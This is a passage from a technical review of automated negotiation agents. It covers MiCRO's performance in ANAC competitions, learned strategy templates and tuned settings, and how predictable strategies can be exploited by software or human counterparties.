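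A kind of symmetry explains this. If both parties have the same number of offers that are at least as good for them as a given Pareto-optimal deal, then that deal's utilities are exactly the balance values. In the nine-offer example, the seller and the buyer each have four offers worth at least 0.6. De Jonge saw no obvious reason why so many ANAC domains should come close to meeting this condition.

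### A lopsided example

The result no longer holds if we change one number in the nine-offer example. Suppose the buyer finds medium delivery almost as good as fast, scoring it 0.9 instead of 0.5, and everything else stays the same. The Nash solution is now a high price with medium delivery, which gives the seller 0.8 and the buyer 0.54, with a product of 0.43. But that deal is second on the seller's list and sixth on the buyer's.

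| Place | Seller's list | Utility | Buyer's new list | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High, slow | 1.0 | Low, fast | 1.0 |
| 2 | High, medium | 0.8 | Low, medium | 0.94 |
| 3 | Middle, slow | 0.7 | Middle, fast | 0.8 |
| 4 | High, fast | 0.6 | Middle, medium | 0.74 |
| 5 | Middle, medium | 0.5 | High, fast | 0.6 |
| 6 | Low, slow | 0.4 | High, medium | 0.54 |

If the seller opens, each agent makes four offers, and the seller then accepts the buyer's fourth, a middle price with medium delivery. The seller gets 0.5 and the buyer 0.74. If the buyer opens, they settle on a high price with fast delivery, worth 0.6 to each. Either way the seller gets much less than the 0.8 it would get in the Nash solution.

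Each agent moves one place down its list of deals for each place the other moves, regardless of how much value it gives up. The buyer has several good deals near the top of its list, so the value of its first four offers falls only from 1.0 to 0.74, while the seller's falls from 1.0 to 0.6. A party that is happy with many different deals therefore has the advantage, although an owner might expect being easy to please to be a disadvantage.

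MiCRO is also no longer the best reply to itself. The seller, which makes the first offer, can do better by repeating an old offer on its fourth turn. The buyer then proposes a middle price with medium delivery, the seller counters with a high price and fast delivery, and the buyer accepts. The seller gets 0.6 instead of 0.5 while staying consistent throughout.

An owner cannot tell from their own preferences alone whether a domain is lopsided, because that also depends on the counterparty's preferences. The owner can at most guess several likely sets of preferences for the counterparty and check what outcome MiCRO would reach with each.

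### Official competitions and three-party talks

De Jonge entered MiCRO in ANAC 2022, where it came ninth of 19. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues report that, in a later analysis, it was the best of those entries by the equilibrium test. In 2023 it came second of 15.

MiCRO's ninth place fits the weakness that de Jonge had described in the entry's documentation, since agents that exploit weak entrants gain points that MiCRO cannot. A firm that mostly meets well-made agents can rely more on the equilibrium result, but the ninth place matters more to a firm that meets many careless agents, because that firm would lose a little on each of those deals.

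MiCRO originally worked only with two parties. With three, an agent has two counterparties that may concede at different speeds. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues let it make a new offer only when both others have made at least as many new offers as it has. If it matched the faster one instead, two MiCRO agents could keep conceding to each other while the third party conceded nothing. They also count accepting an offer as a concession, because otherwise three MiCRO agents can get stuck repeating themselves.

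They tested this version against the winners of ANAC 2015, 2017 and 2018 in ten scenarios from 2015. Every possible group of three agents, including groups with several copies of one agent, negotiated under every assignment of the three sets of preferences. The table gives utilities multiplied by 100.

| Agent | Average utility | Average when a deal was made | Deals made |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 81.40 | 87.53 | 92.62% |
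| AgreeableAgent2018 | 80.46 | 81.70 | 98.33% |
| PonPoko | 79.59 | 88.07 | 89.64% |
| Atlas3 | 75.84 | 76.51 | 99.00% |

The standard errors of the top two averages are 0.35 and 0.32, so the gap of 0.94 is borderline, at about two standard errors of the difference. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues accept that it may be noise. The difference in failure rates is clearer, with MiCRO's talks breaking down about 7% of the time and AgreeableAgent2018's less than 2%. An owner who needs the goods by Friday may be better off with a slightly lower average and far fewer breakdowns.

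In three-party negotiations, three MiCROs formed an empirical equilibrium, scoring 0.837 each. Three PonPokos also formed one, but scored only 0.746 each. Against other pairs of opponents, MiCRO sometimes fell further behind the best choice than it had in the two-party tests. Against two copies of Atlas3, it scored 0.91, while AgreeableAgent2018 scored 0.99. Against one MiCRO and one PonPoko, it scored 0.63, the lowest of the four choices, while the best scored 0.70.

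### Good strategy or easy test

De Jonge concludes from these results that the test domains are too simple to show whether opponent modelling helps, since an agent without an opponent model can match agents with elaborate ones. Someone who favours restriction could instead take the results to mean that simple strategies are good enough, but De Jonge still considers opponent modelling an essential part of automated negotiation. De Jonge wants researchers to test new agents in harder settings, such as the very large domains of ANAC 2014, where utility is not additive, or the board game Diplomacy. Researchers who keep using the old domains should, in De Jonge's view, at least compare their agents with MiCRO, which is intended as a benchmark and not for practical use or for negotiating with people.

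The two conclusions are compatible. An owner needs a test that resembles the negotiations the agent will face, even if that test is easy. If a firm negotiates with other firms' software over a few issues, with a fixed menu of possible deals and roughly additive preferences, de Jonge's results are direct evidence that it would lose little by using a simple strategy, however easy the test domains are.

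We lack evidence that real negotiations share the symmetry of the test domains. People made those domains by hand, sometimes with a real situation in mind, and de Jonge found no obvious reason for the symmetry, so there is little reason to expect it elsewhere. Changing a single score was enough to produce the lopsided example. The evidence therefore supports the premise for negotiations with this symmetry, and an owner who wants to rely on it has to argue that theirs has it too.

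MiCRO probably doesn't suit negotiations with people, because a person might make only ten offers in a whole negotiation. In a domain with 10,000 possible deals, a MiCRO agent would respond with the ten or eleven deals it likes best, about the top 0.1% of its list, and the person would see no real concession.

### Linked deals and supply chains

ANAC no longer uses the old domains, and its newer contests are closer to the harder tests de Jonge asked for. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) describes a main league in which one agent, the centre, bargained with several others in turn, and its utility depended on the combination of deals. In one scenario, a job hunter negotiated salary and office days with several employers and kept the best offer. In another, a buyer wanted a set total, such as ten units,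 and lost utility for buying more or less.

MiCRO cannot work here without changes, because it needs one fixed ranking of offers. A buyer who wants ten units may at first prefer an offer of ten to an offer of four, but prefer the offer of four after buying six. The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of deals, and several teams' agents had memory problems.

RUFL and SAC Agent tied for first place with a score of 0.399. RUFL built a tree of the deals that might follow, estimated how likely and how valuable each branch was, and limited the tree's depth to save time. SAC Agent used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. UFunAtAgent came third with 0.382.

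SAC Agent is a time-dependent strategy in which the learned part only controls how fast it concedes, so this result is less of a defeat for simple strategies than it looks. SAC Agent and UFunAtAgent, two of the top three agents, also treated each negotiation as if no further deals would follow, although Aydoğan and colleagues say that this limits an agent's performance. The agents that considered future deals needed far more computing time, which may have cancelled much of the benefit.

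The ranking also changed considerably between the qualifying round and the final. According to ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025), UFunAtAgent had come eleventh of the 12 finalists in the qualifying round, while ProbaBot, which had come second in that round, did not finish in the top three in the final. A gap of a few places in a single tournament is therefore weak evidence that one kind of strategy is better than another.

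In the supply-chain league, agents run factories that buy materials and sell products, bargaining with many suppliers and customers at once. They are scored on profit. Aydoğan and colleagues report that in 2025, for the second year in a row, the winners relied on rules of thumb specific to the trade rather than complex opponent modelling.

The Standard track lets factories store goods and negotiate delivery dates. Its winner, AS0, set minimum prices from its expected manufacturing and storage costs, so that every contract should add to profit. In the OneShot track, where goods perish each day, three new agents tied for the win. CostAverseAgent put avoiding losses ahead of seeking profit, AlmostEqualAgent aimed for quick deals that shared the surplus in proportion, and Rchan used a more elaborate model of the market and of how much to demand. All three scored about 1.09, as did CautiousOneShotAgent,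 the winner from 2024. Finalists had outperformed the previous winner every year since 2020, so this tie may mean that progress in the track is levelling off.

These results support simple strategies in a setting much closer to business than the old domains. A factory owner could easily follow a rule such as "never sell below cost plus storage". But people who knew the game well had written these rules, and a general menu of negotiation strategies would not include them. An owner in another trade would need someone to work out the equivalent rules.

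The 2026 results provide little evidence about simple strategies in two-party talks. ANAC announced the winners in Bremen in August. The season's closing leaderboard, which is separate from the final standings, lists ChangAgent first with 5,154 points, ahead of AgentNexus_2.0 with 5,092 (ANAC, 2026). The leaderboard does not describe how the agents work, and the scores include the extra point for misleading the counterparty. MiCRO could not have earned any of that point, and its new offers, made in exact order of preference, would have revealed its preference ranking.

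The final leaderboards of the supply-chain league are more useful, because some of the 2025 winners competed again. In the OneShot track, Rchan came third and AlmostEqualAgent fifth, both within 1.5% of the leader's score. In the Standard track, AS0 fell to tenth and scored 7% less than the leader, HorizonAwareAgent. A firm that kept its 2025 strategy would have lost very little by the following summer if its goods were perishable, but noticeably more if it had to plan storage and delivery.

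## Readable strategies whose settings are learned

MiCRO has no settings, but most readable strategies do, and changing them can reverse how an agent bargains. A time-dependent seller with e = 0.2 and one with e = 5 follow the same formula but bargain in opposite ways. People can compromise between plain rules and opaque agents by writing the form of a strategy and letting a machine learn its settings, as with SAC Agent's rate of concession in ANAC 2025. How much the owner still understands depends on how many settings the machine controls, how often it changes them and whether the owner can see them.

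### Strategy templates

*Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis, 2020) presents an agent called ANESIA that is built around strategy templates. A template divides the negotiation into phases and lists the tactics the agent may use in each. People set the number of phases and write the list, and the agent learns how long each phase lasts, which of the listed tactics to use, and the tactics' parameters.

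ANESIA has one template for accepting offers and another for making them. Each acceptance tactic sets a minimum, and an offer must meet every minimum switched on in the current phase. The possible minimums are:

- the worth of the offer the agent would otherwise make next;
- a quantile of the offers received so far, which changes with time as a·t + b, where a and b are learned;
- a fixed threshold, also learned;
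- a moving threshold, which a neural network sets during the talks.

For its own offers, the agent can follow a hard-headed schedule, pick a random offer above the moving threshold, or take the counterparty's last offer and change the issue its owner cares about least. It can also choose among the deals it believes to be Pareto optimal, giving a weight of a·t + b to its owner's utility and the rest to the counterparty's.

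Before deployment, a search program tries many versions of the templates against three agents from ANAC 2019 and keeps those with the highest average utility. The network that sets the moving threshold first trains on records of AgentGG, one of those three agents, and then improves by reinforcement learning. Its inputs include the time, the counterparty's best offer, and the average and spread of the counterparty's offers. Its reward is the utility of any deal, or minus one if the negotiation breaks down.

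### One template in plain words

Bagga and colleagues print one acceptance strategy that the program learned. In the table, t is the share of the time that has passed.

| Phase | Learned minimums | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40% | Moving threshold; fixed threshold | Accept an offer that clears both thresholds |
| 40 to 70% | Own next offer; quantile 1.27 − 0.67t | Accept an offer that matches the agent's own next one and is the best so far, relaxing to the best fifth |
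| 70 to 95% | Own next offer; quantile 0.90 − 0.21t | The same, but the offer need only be in the best quarter, relaxing to the best 30% |
| 95 to 100% | Moving threshold | Accept an offer that clears the network's threshold |

An owner with a list of the offers received could apply the quantile rules by hand. But in the last phase, when hard-headed counterparties make most of their concessions, the strategy depends entirely on a number from the network, so the owner needs to set a minimum for that number.

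A learned rule for making offers is easier to read and more alarming. The agent follows a hard-headed schedule for the first 40% of the time. From 40% to 90%, it picks Pareto-optimal deals with a weight of 0.6 − 0.75t on its owner's utility, where t is the fraction of time elapsed. That weight is only 0.3 when this phase begins, falls to zero at 80%, and is negative for the rest of the phase. In the last 10% of the time, the agent makes small changes to the counterparty's last offer.

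In the nine-offer example, a seller with a weight of 0.3 and an accurate model of the buyer would propose a low price with fast delivery, an offer worth nothing to the seller. Bagga and colleagues state that ANESIA never proposes an offer below its moving threshold, which would block this one. The printed rule omits that safeguard, so even an owner who studied the rule carefully would predict the wrong offers.

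### How the templates performed

Bagga and colleagues tested ANESIA against eight leading agents from ANAC 2017 to 2019, in 23,040 negotiations across eight domains. They also ran two ablations, tests that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. The first removed the templates and left the moving threshold as the only acceptance rule. The second kept the templates but skipped the network's training on earlier negotiations.

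| Version | Average utility | Average when a deal was made | Deals made | PonPoko's average utility in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ANESIA | 0.66 | 0.95 | 51% | 0.76 |
| Without templates | 0.65 | 0.87 | 56% | 0.71 |
| Without earlier training | 0.67 | 0.74 | 80% | 0.73 |

The paper's claim that ANESIA outperforms its rivals holds if only completed deals are counted. When failed negotiations are included, ANESIA tied for sixth of nine. The averages also imply that a failed negotiation still scored about 0.36 in this test. If failures had scored zero, ANESIA would have averaged about 0.48. In the training domains, against the three agents it had trained with, ANESIA averaged 0.39, while KakeSoba averaged 0.71.

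ANESIA was at a disadvantage because it was given its owner's ranking of only 5% or 10% of the possible deals, whereas the agents from 2017 and 2018 were given their owners' full preferences. But FSEGA2019, which had the same disadvantage, averaged 0.74 and made a deal in 83% of its negotiations. The network is the one part of ANESIA's strategy that an owner cannot read, and Bagga and colleagues trace the low agreement rate to it, because it learned to raise the moving threshold and hold out for excellent deals.

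In the ablations, removing the templates changed the average by only 0.01. This suggests that the templates made little difference, but each version played in its own tournament, where the rivals' scores changed too. The version without templates was also still restricted to a single acceptance rule and two ways of making offers.

Two years later, Bagga and colleagues let neural networks choose the phases, tactics and numbers separately for each negotiation. Against agents from ANAC 2017, the new agent averaged 0.90, compared with 0.70 for ANESIA and 0.75 for the best of the other agents. Against agents from 2018, the corresponding averages were 0.86, 0.74 and 0.78. These gains are large, but Bagga and colleagues report that the agent reached a deal in every 2017 negotiation, so its average over all negotiations should equal its average over successful ones. They give 0.90 for the first and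 0.93 for the second.

The improvement makes the strategy harder for its owner to understand. The learned acceptance strategy has two phases in a domain about planning a party and three in one about buying groceries, with different tactics in each. An owner who had mastered the party rules would have to learn new rules for groceries, and would need to see them before the negotiation began.

### Tuning one rule by machine

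A machine can also set the numbers once, before any negotiation, and then leave them alone. Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2020), in *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies*, did this for an agent with 13 settings. Four of them govern acceptance and three govern the choice of offers. The other six control only how the program searches for good offers, so an owner can ignore them. The agent gives each possible offer ω a score and proposes the offer with the highest:

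score(ω, t) = F(t)·u(ω) + (1 − F(t))·g(ω)

F(t) = δ × (1 − t^(1/e))

Here u(ω) is the owner's utility, and g(ω) is the agent's estimate of how well the offer suits the counterparty. F(t) is the weight on u(ω), which falls from δ at the start to zero at the deadline, at a speed that depends on e. A third setting selects one of five versions of g.

Trying every combination of settings would take too long. The training set paired 20 opponents with 56 scenarios, and at one minute per negotiation a single pass through all 1,120 pairs takes more than 18 hours. Renting and colleagues therefore used SMAC, a general program for tuning algorithms, which works as follows:

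1. It tries some settings in a few negotiations and records the utility.
2. It fits a statistical model that predicts utility from the settings and from features of the negotiation, such as the number of possible deals and how far the opponent usually concedes.
3. It picks settings that the model rates highly and races them against the best found so far, dropping poor ones early.
4. It repeats these steps until the time runs out.

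The researchers ran 300 copies of this search for four hours each. On new opponents and scenarios, the best settings it found averaged 0.795, and settings the researchers had chosen by hand averaged 0.763. Settings from an older paper, which conceded much faster, averaged 0.563. Switching from the older settings to the hand-chosen ones therefore raised the average about six times as much as the search did afterward.

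In a tournament with 16 other agents, the tuned agent beat the runner-up, SimpleAgent, by 5.1%. This margin does not show how much performance is lost by keeping a strategy readable, because the two agents differ in their whole design and nobody measured how well an owner could follow either of them. The 4.2% gain over the hand-picked settings is more useful to an owner. It compares two versions of the same rule, so tuning improved results without making the rule harder to read.

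Among the plainer strategies in the same tournament, a standard hard-headed schedule averaged 0.662 and a linear one 0.600. An owner who insisted on a schedule simple enough to draw on paper would seem to lose at least 0.13, but Renting and colleagues did not tune these schedules, so some of that loss may come from poor settings.

The winning settings are easy to put into words. With δ = 0.961 and e = 0.00105, the agent puts 96% of the weight on its owner's utility until the last half second of a one-minute negotiation. After 92.5% of the time has passed, it also accepts any offer at least as good as the average of recent offers. An owner reading this second rule could spot that a buyer can exploit it by repeating one bad offer, which lowers the average to that offer and leads the agent to accept it. An owner would want to add a minimum acceptable offer, which this experiment left out by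 setting aside reservation values.

Two other runs of the search found settings that scored 0.792 and 0.789 with a different version of g. When several settings perform almost equally well, an owner can choose the easiest one to explain.

### Choosing from a portfolio

A single tuned rule has to be used against every counterparty. Renting (2025), in *Learning in automated negotiation*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, describes the learned selector that won a simulated ANAC tournament. The method first tunes one strategy as before. It then tunes a second, which is rewarded only for negotiations where it outperforms the first, and adds more strategies in the same way. Finally, it trains a selector to choose among them based on features of the scenario and the opponent's past behaviour.

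Renting compared the learned selector with a perfect one, which always picks the best available strategy for each opponent and scenario. In this test, the learned selector already had information about every opponent.

| Strategies on the menu | Perfect selector | Learned selector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| 2 | 0.824 | 0.785 |
| 3 | 0.832 | 0.776 |
| 4 | 0.840 | 0.784 |

Nearly all the gain comes from adding the second strategy, so an owner who wants to understand every strategy on the menu could limit it to two.

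In the tournament itself, the agent had to learn about its opponents as it played, and it used the first strategy in its first two meetings with each. With three strategies it averaged 0.788, which is 6.2% more than with the first strategy alone. Part of this gain is due to the first strategy being a weak baseline, since the third strategy alone would have averaged 0.754 on the test set.

The owner can predict a firm start without knowing which strategy the selector chose, because all four keep more than nine-tenths of the weight on the owner's utility for the first four-fifths of the time. The strategies differ mainly near the deadline, so the owner needs to know the choice to predict how the agent will behave then. Renting also warns that the method has no safeguard to detect when the portfolio has stopped working or when a counterparty is exploiting it.

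### Settings that change after each negotiation

Some agents adjust themselves from one negotiation to the next, which the ANAC 2022 contest encouraged. Renting, who helped organise the contest, later reran it with 427,500 negotiations. The top four of the 19 agents all learned between negotiations and averaged between 0.721 and 0.739. MiCRO, which does not learn, came tenth with 0.640.

DreamTeam109Agent, which came third, keeps a percentage for each counterparty. The percentage determines how far down its list of deals the agent will go, and the agent raises it after poor results. An owner could follow this rule by checking one number per counterparty, provided the agent displayed it. The agent also uses the counterparty's past speed to guess when the last round has come. When Renting erased every agent's memory after each negotiation, DreamTeam109Agent fell to 17th.

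Learning did not always help. SmartAgent ranked lower with its memory than without it, and AgentFO2's results worsened over the course of a longer tournament. An owner who approved the starting rule would have to keep checking how learning had changed it.

### A network that makes every move

End-to-end reinforcement learning removes the written rule. Renting trained a neural network to accept or make a new offer based directly on the state of the negotiation. The network represents the issues and their possible values as a graph, so it can handle negotiations of different sizes. Training took two million steps in randomly generated scenarios with a deadline of 40 rounds.

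The network did well against four simple opponents, including hard-headed, linear and conceding agents, even in scenarios that were not in its training. When Renting added agents from ANAC 2022 to both the training and the test, the network did much worse against all opponents, including the simple ones it had beaten before. Renting suspects that the network had too little information about the opponent's history, since its input held only the latest offers and how often each value had appeared. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a larger network with a fuller record could achieve.

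The owner of such an agent has no rules to read and can learn its habits only by watching it. Renting openly accepts this loss, arguing that strategies for complex negotiations will probably be hard to explain whatever the method. Renting favours the single network partly because it is conceptually simpler than a stack of separate tuning and selection programs. That simplicity helps the researcher build the agent but doesn't help the owner predict it. In the thesis's experiments, the readable rules with learned settings also did better against competition agents, though the tests were not the same.

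### Turning templates into English

If the mathematics makes learned templates hard to understand, translating them into English might help. *Towards Explainable Strategy Templates using NLP Transformers* (Bagga and Stathis, 2023) proposes a way to do this. One program splits the formula into its parts, another works out what each part stands for, and a set of rules turns the parts into basic sentences. GPT-4 makes the sentences more natural, and a further step adapts them for experts or lay readers. A person then checks the result, possibly with help from a second language model.

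The paper works through one example, the party strategy, and reports no test with users. Its lay description of the strategy would explain little to an owner. For the first phase, it says the agent checks whether "our offer's value" is at least as good as "another number we determine". This is wrong, because the agent is judging the counterparty's offer. For the second phase, it says to choose the larger of u and "the number we get from our special formula".

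The second rule would be more useful if it read, "After the first 4% of the time, accept an offer only if it is worth at least u and beats about 60% of the offers received so far." This version contains no formula, and an owner who knew u could use it to predict what the agent will accept. The lay version removed the notation but also the numbers, which the owner needs. When a neural network sets a number during the talks, the rule can't state it in advance, so the agent would have to display it.

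### What each step buys

The measured gains, all with failed negotiations counted, are as follows.

| Step | Before | After | What the owner can still know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person replaces outdated settings | 0.563 | 0.763 | The rule and its numbers |
| A machine tunes the same rule | 0.763 | 0.795 | The rule and its numbers |
| A machine chooses among three tuned rules | 0.742 | 0.788 | Each rule, and the choice if the agent announces it |
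| Networks reset a template for each negotiation | 0.70 and 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.86 | The list of tactics, and the current rules if the agent displays them |
| A network makes every move | – | No comparable figure | Habits learned by watching |

The rows come from different tournaments, so the gains cannot be added up. A single tuned rule scored 0.795 in one test and 0.742 in another that dropped easy opponents such as a Conceder. The margins also depend on which agents take part. Renting worked out the winner for each of the 524,268 possible groups of two or more agents from ANAC 2022, and every agent won at least one.

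Machine tuning is the easiest step for an owner to justify, because it improves results by about 4% and leaves the rule as readable as before. A small portfolio adds a similar gain if the agent announces its choice. Among the steps with a measured gain, resetting the whole template improved results the most but also reduced readability the most.

None of these experiments compares the same agent with and without a restriction, so none measures how much utility the restriction loses. Such a test would train one learning agent three times, with the same opponents, information and amount of training. The first version could make any move, the second would have to use a template with a threshold set by a network, and the third would have to use a template with all its numbers fixed and visible. The difference in average utility between the first and third versions would measure the effect of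 the restriction. Researchers should also repeat the test with more training. With little training, the restricted agent might even do better than the unrestricted one, because a machine can search a small set of strategies more thoroughly than a large one.

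## How software and human opponents respond to a predictable agent

In the tournaments described so far, agents had to guess which strategy the other side was using. An owner who picks from a short menu of plain strategies cannot rely on opponents having to guess for long. As Vente and colleagues object, the counterparty may then predict whatever the owner can, and exploit it. How much predictability hurts the owner depends heavily on the strategy and on whether the counterparty is a program or a person.

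### Waiting out a fixed schedule

Suppose the seller in the nine-offer example concedes in a straight line from 1 to 0.3 by a deadline that both sides know, so that its target at time t is 1 − 0.7t. If the buyer also concedes in a straight line, with a target that falls to zero, they settle halfway through on a high price with fast delivery, worth 0.6 to each side.

A buyer that knows the schedule does better by waiting. It repeats its opening demand and rejects every offer until about 93% of the time has passed. By then the seller's target is below 0.35, and the offer closest to that target is a middle price with fast delivery. The buyer accepts and gets 0.8 instead of 0.6, while the seller gets 0.3 instead of 0.6.

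Keeping the numbers secret helps the seller only a little. If the seller hides e, the speed of concession, the buyer no longer knows when the good offer will come, but it still comes before the deadline. With e = 0.2, it comes in the last 1.5% of the time, which is one or two rounds out of 100. Hiding the floor does little more. If the floor were 0.6, a buyer that waited would get a high price and fast delivery, the same deal it would have reached by conceding. A secret floor hurts only a buyer that insists on one particular deal and asks for more than the floor allows.

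Waiting is this attractive because the buyer loses nothing by it. If deals lost value over time, the buyer would have to compare 0.6 at the halfway point with 0.8 at the deadline, after discounting both. With a steady discount, settling at the halfway point would be better if a deal at the deadline kept less than about 56% of its original value.

The seller can also make waiting risky. Suppose that after offering a high price with fast delivery, the agent ends the talks with probability p before conceding more. The buyer can take 0.6 now or wait for an average of 0.8 × (1 − p), so waiting is better only if p is below 0.25. An owner can easily understand a rule such as "offer this deal, then walk away three times in ten". But a buyer who doesn't know about the risk will wait anyway, which lowers the seller's average from 0.3 to 0.21.

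In *Automated Negotiations*, a review of agents that researchers had tested on people, Lin and Kraus credit randomness with a similar benefit. Three of the seven agents they describe made some choices at random, which they argue made the agents harder to manipulate. Lin and Kraus don't report testing any agent both with and without the randomness.

### Rules that respond to the counterparty

A tit-for-tat seller concedes nothing to a buyer who waits, because it has no concession to copy. Waiting doesn't work against MiCRO either, because it concedes one step for each new offer it receives. If the buyer keeps repeating its opening demand, a MiCRO seller stops at a high price with medium delivery. That deal is worth only 0.3 to the buyer, compared with 0.6 if the buyer concedes in return. Both rules are as easy to predict as the straight line, but the buyer can predict only how the seller will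 respond to its offers.

A buyer that also knows the seller's full ranking of the offers can still beat MiCRO in this example. The buyer draws out concessions by proposing deals it doesn't want, each just short of what the seller would accept at that moment.

| Buyer's offer | Worth to buyer | Worth to seller | Least the seller accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, slow | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| High, fast | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
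| Middle, medium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Low, slow | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Low, medium | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Middle, fast | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The seller accepts the sixth offer, and the buyer gets 0.8, as much as it got by waiting out the straight line. The trick breaks de Jonge's consistency condition, so it doesn't contradict the theorem about MiCRO. It is also dangerous for the buyer, because if the seller ranked a middle price with slow delivery just one place higher, it would accept the first bluff and leave the buyer with 0.2. The seller's owner can block the trick by setting a reservation value of 0.5, because the seller then never goes below that.

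### Recognising a strategy from its offers

A counterparty has to know which strategy an agent is using before it can exploit the agent in either of these ways. Li, Murukannaiah and Jonker (2021), in *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies*, trained a neural network to identify an opponent's strategy from the offers. The opponent used one of ten strategies: a random one, a standard hard-headed schedule and eight ANAC finalists from 2014 to 2017. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

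The detecting agent played a version of tit-for-tat to keep the talks from ending early or breaking down. It negotiated 50 times against each strategy for each combination of preferences, with a deadline of 100 rounds. In each round, the network received the utility of both sides' latest offers, the change since the previous round, and a label for the kind of move, such as a concession or a step that hurt both sides. When the opponent's utilities were unknown, the agent estimated them from how often each value had appeared in the opponent's offers.

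The table gives the average accuracy over four domains.

| What the detector had trained on | After 60 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The same domain and the same set of possible preferences | 62% | 92% |
| The same domain but different preferences | 40% | 61% |
| A different domain | 31% | 50% |

With different preferences, accuracy after 60 rounds varied widely between domains, from 19% in one with 18 possible deals to 61% in one with 972. Li and colleagues explain that an agent making 100 offers in the 18-deal domain must repeat itself at least 82 times, so an agent that concedes steadily looks much like one that holds firm. Recognition was easier when the two sides' interests conflicted more, perhaps because strategies then differ more.

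Much of the accuracy also comes too late to be useful in the same negotiation. Under the most favourable conditions in the table, it was 67% after 80 rounds and rose to 92% at the end. Li and colleagues attribute the late rise to the finalists' tendency to hold firm until their last few offers. By then the counterparty has few chances left to respond, although it can use what it learned if the same two agents meet again. An owner who sends the same agent to the same supplier every month is therefore more exposed than one who sells to strangers.

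A menu of plain strategies probably makes recognition easier. Li and colleagues' network only had to choose among ten strategies it had trained on, and they expect unfamiliar strategies to be much harder to recognize. A firm that publishes a menu of five gives its counterparties the complete list to train on. However, Li and colleagues did not measure how much utility the network could gain by identifying a strategy correctly. Adapting well to an opponent does not guarantee success either. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) found that the most adaptive strategies in the ANAC 2011 competition held up against many kinds of opponent but did not necessarily win.

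### When it helps to be predictable

The economist Thomas Schelling described the opposite case in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A party that visibly gives up its freedom to concede can force the other side to concede instead. One of his examples is a bargaining agent whose instructions are hard or impossible to change. The tactic requires the other side to see both the instructions and their inflexibility.

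Suppose an instruction limits the seller's agent to deals worth at least 0.8 to the seller. That leaves a high price with slow delivery, which is worth nothing to the buyer, and a high price with medium delivery, which is worth 0.3 to the buyer. If the buyer is sure that nobody can change the instruction, it accepts the deal with medium delivery, because the alternative is no deal. The seller gets 0.8 instead of the 0.6 it would get at the Nash solution, because the buyer can predict the agent perfectly.

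A buyer that doubts the instruction is genuine may hold out for a high price with fast delivery. If q is the probability the buyer assigns to the instruction being genuine, holding out is worth 0.6 × (1 − q) on average. Giving in is worth 0.3, so the buyer gives in only if q is above one half. A buyer that never sees the instruction has little reason to think it that likely, since any seller can call an offer final. If the buyer holds out and the instruction is real, the seller's agent cannot change its offer, so the talks fail and both sides get nothing.

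An instruction to hold firm can work against some software agents even when they cannot see it. A buyer that follows a fixed schedule concedes regardless of what the seller does. De Jonge observed that many ANAC agents give way to firm opponents, and these agents judge firmness from the offers alone. But if the counterparty takes firmness for a bluff, or has already committed itself to a tough position, the instruction only makes a breakdown more likely.

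Commitment also conflicts with oversight. An owner who can overrule the agent during the talks can also give in, and a buyer who knows this will ask to speak to the owner. One way to reduce the conflict is to let the owner block deals but not lower the agent's floor until the talks are over. The buyer then gains nothing by appealing to the owner. However, an owner who set the floor too high cannot correct it in time to save the deal.

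### A contest in misleading the other side

ANAC's main league for 2026 rewarded agents for making their preferences hard to infer. ANAC gives the example of Anna and Bart, who are dividing a basket of fruit. Anna likes cherries best, then apples, then bananas, and Bart's ranking is the reverse. If both are honest, Anna gets the cherries, Bart gets the bananas, and they split the apples. But if Anna pretends that bananas are her favourite too, she can offer Bart the bananas in return for all the apples and cherries. Bart thinks this is generous, and Anna gets her two favourite fruits.

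The league measures how accurately an agent has modelled its opponent with a rank correlation d, which is 1 if the estimated order of the deals is exactly right and −1 if it is exactly reversed. An agent's accuracy is (1 + d) / 2, and its share of the extra point is

share = own accuracy / (own accuracy + opponent's accuracy)

If both agents have an accuracy of 0.8, each gets half a point. If one lowers the other's accuracy to 0.4 by misleading it, the misleading agent's share rises to 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.67. That agent could therefore give up 0.16 of its advantage from the deal and still come out ahead. No one pays a real seller for confusing the buyer, so deception is worth only what it adds to the owner's deal, as in Anna's case.

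Like MiCRO, time-dependent strategies do badly on this measure because the order of their offers reveals much of their owner's ranking. But Anna's trick is also simple. An owner could easily understand the rule "pretend to want what the other side wants, then trade it away", but would also be responsible for the lie.

### What people do with a predictable agent

People usually bargain by following rules rather than by working out the best reply. Rosenfeld and Kraus studied these rules in *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*. According to aspiration adaptation theory, first proposed by the economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten, people facing a complicated decision rank their goals by urgency and set a "good enough" level for each. They then work on one goal at a time and lower a level if they find they can't reach it.

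In one experiment, 53 people described how they would shop for an item sold at different prices in different stores. The best rule was to buy as soon as the price fell below 789, but nobody gave exactly that rule. Five judges found, on average, that about 28 people described a rule with a fallback. They would buy if the price was below some level, but after a certain number of stores they would settle for the cheapest one seen. When another group wrote programs for the same task, the judges found this kind of rule in about 29 of 41.

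Rosenfeld and Kraus also examined more than 100 negotiations between people, about either a job with six issues or a tobacco trade agreement with five. In an average turn, a person asked for more on 1.3 to 1.4 issues and gave way on about as many. People's agreements were worth less to them than those produced by equilibrium strategies, in which each side makes its best reply to the other. The gap was about 20% in the job negotiation and 60% in the trade negotiation.

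These findings suggest that a person is less likely than a program to find exactly when a linear seller offers the most. Someone who starts with a high target and settles for less as time runs out behaves much like a time-dependent agent, and a patient counterparty can exploit that. MiCRO's offers may look odd to such a person. In the nine-offer example, the seller changes both issues at each of its last two steps.

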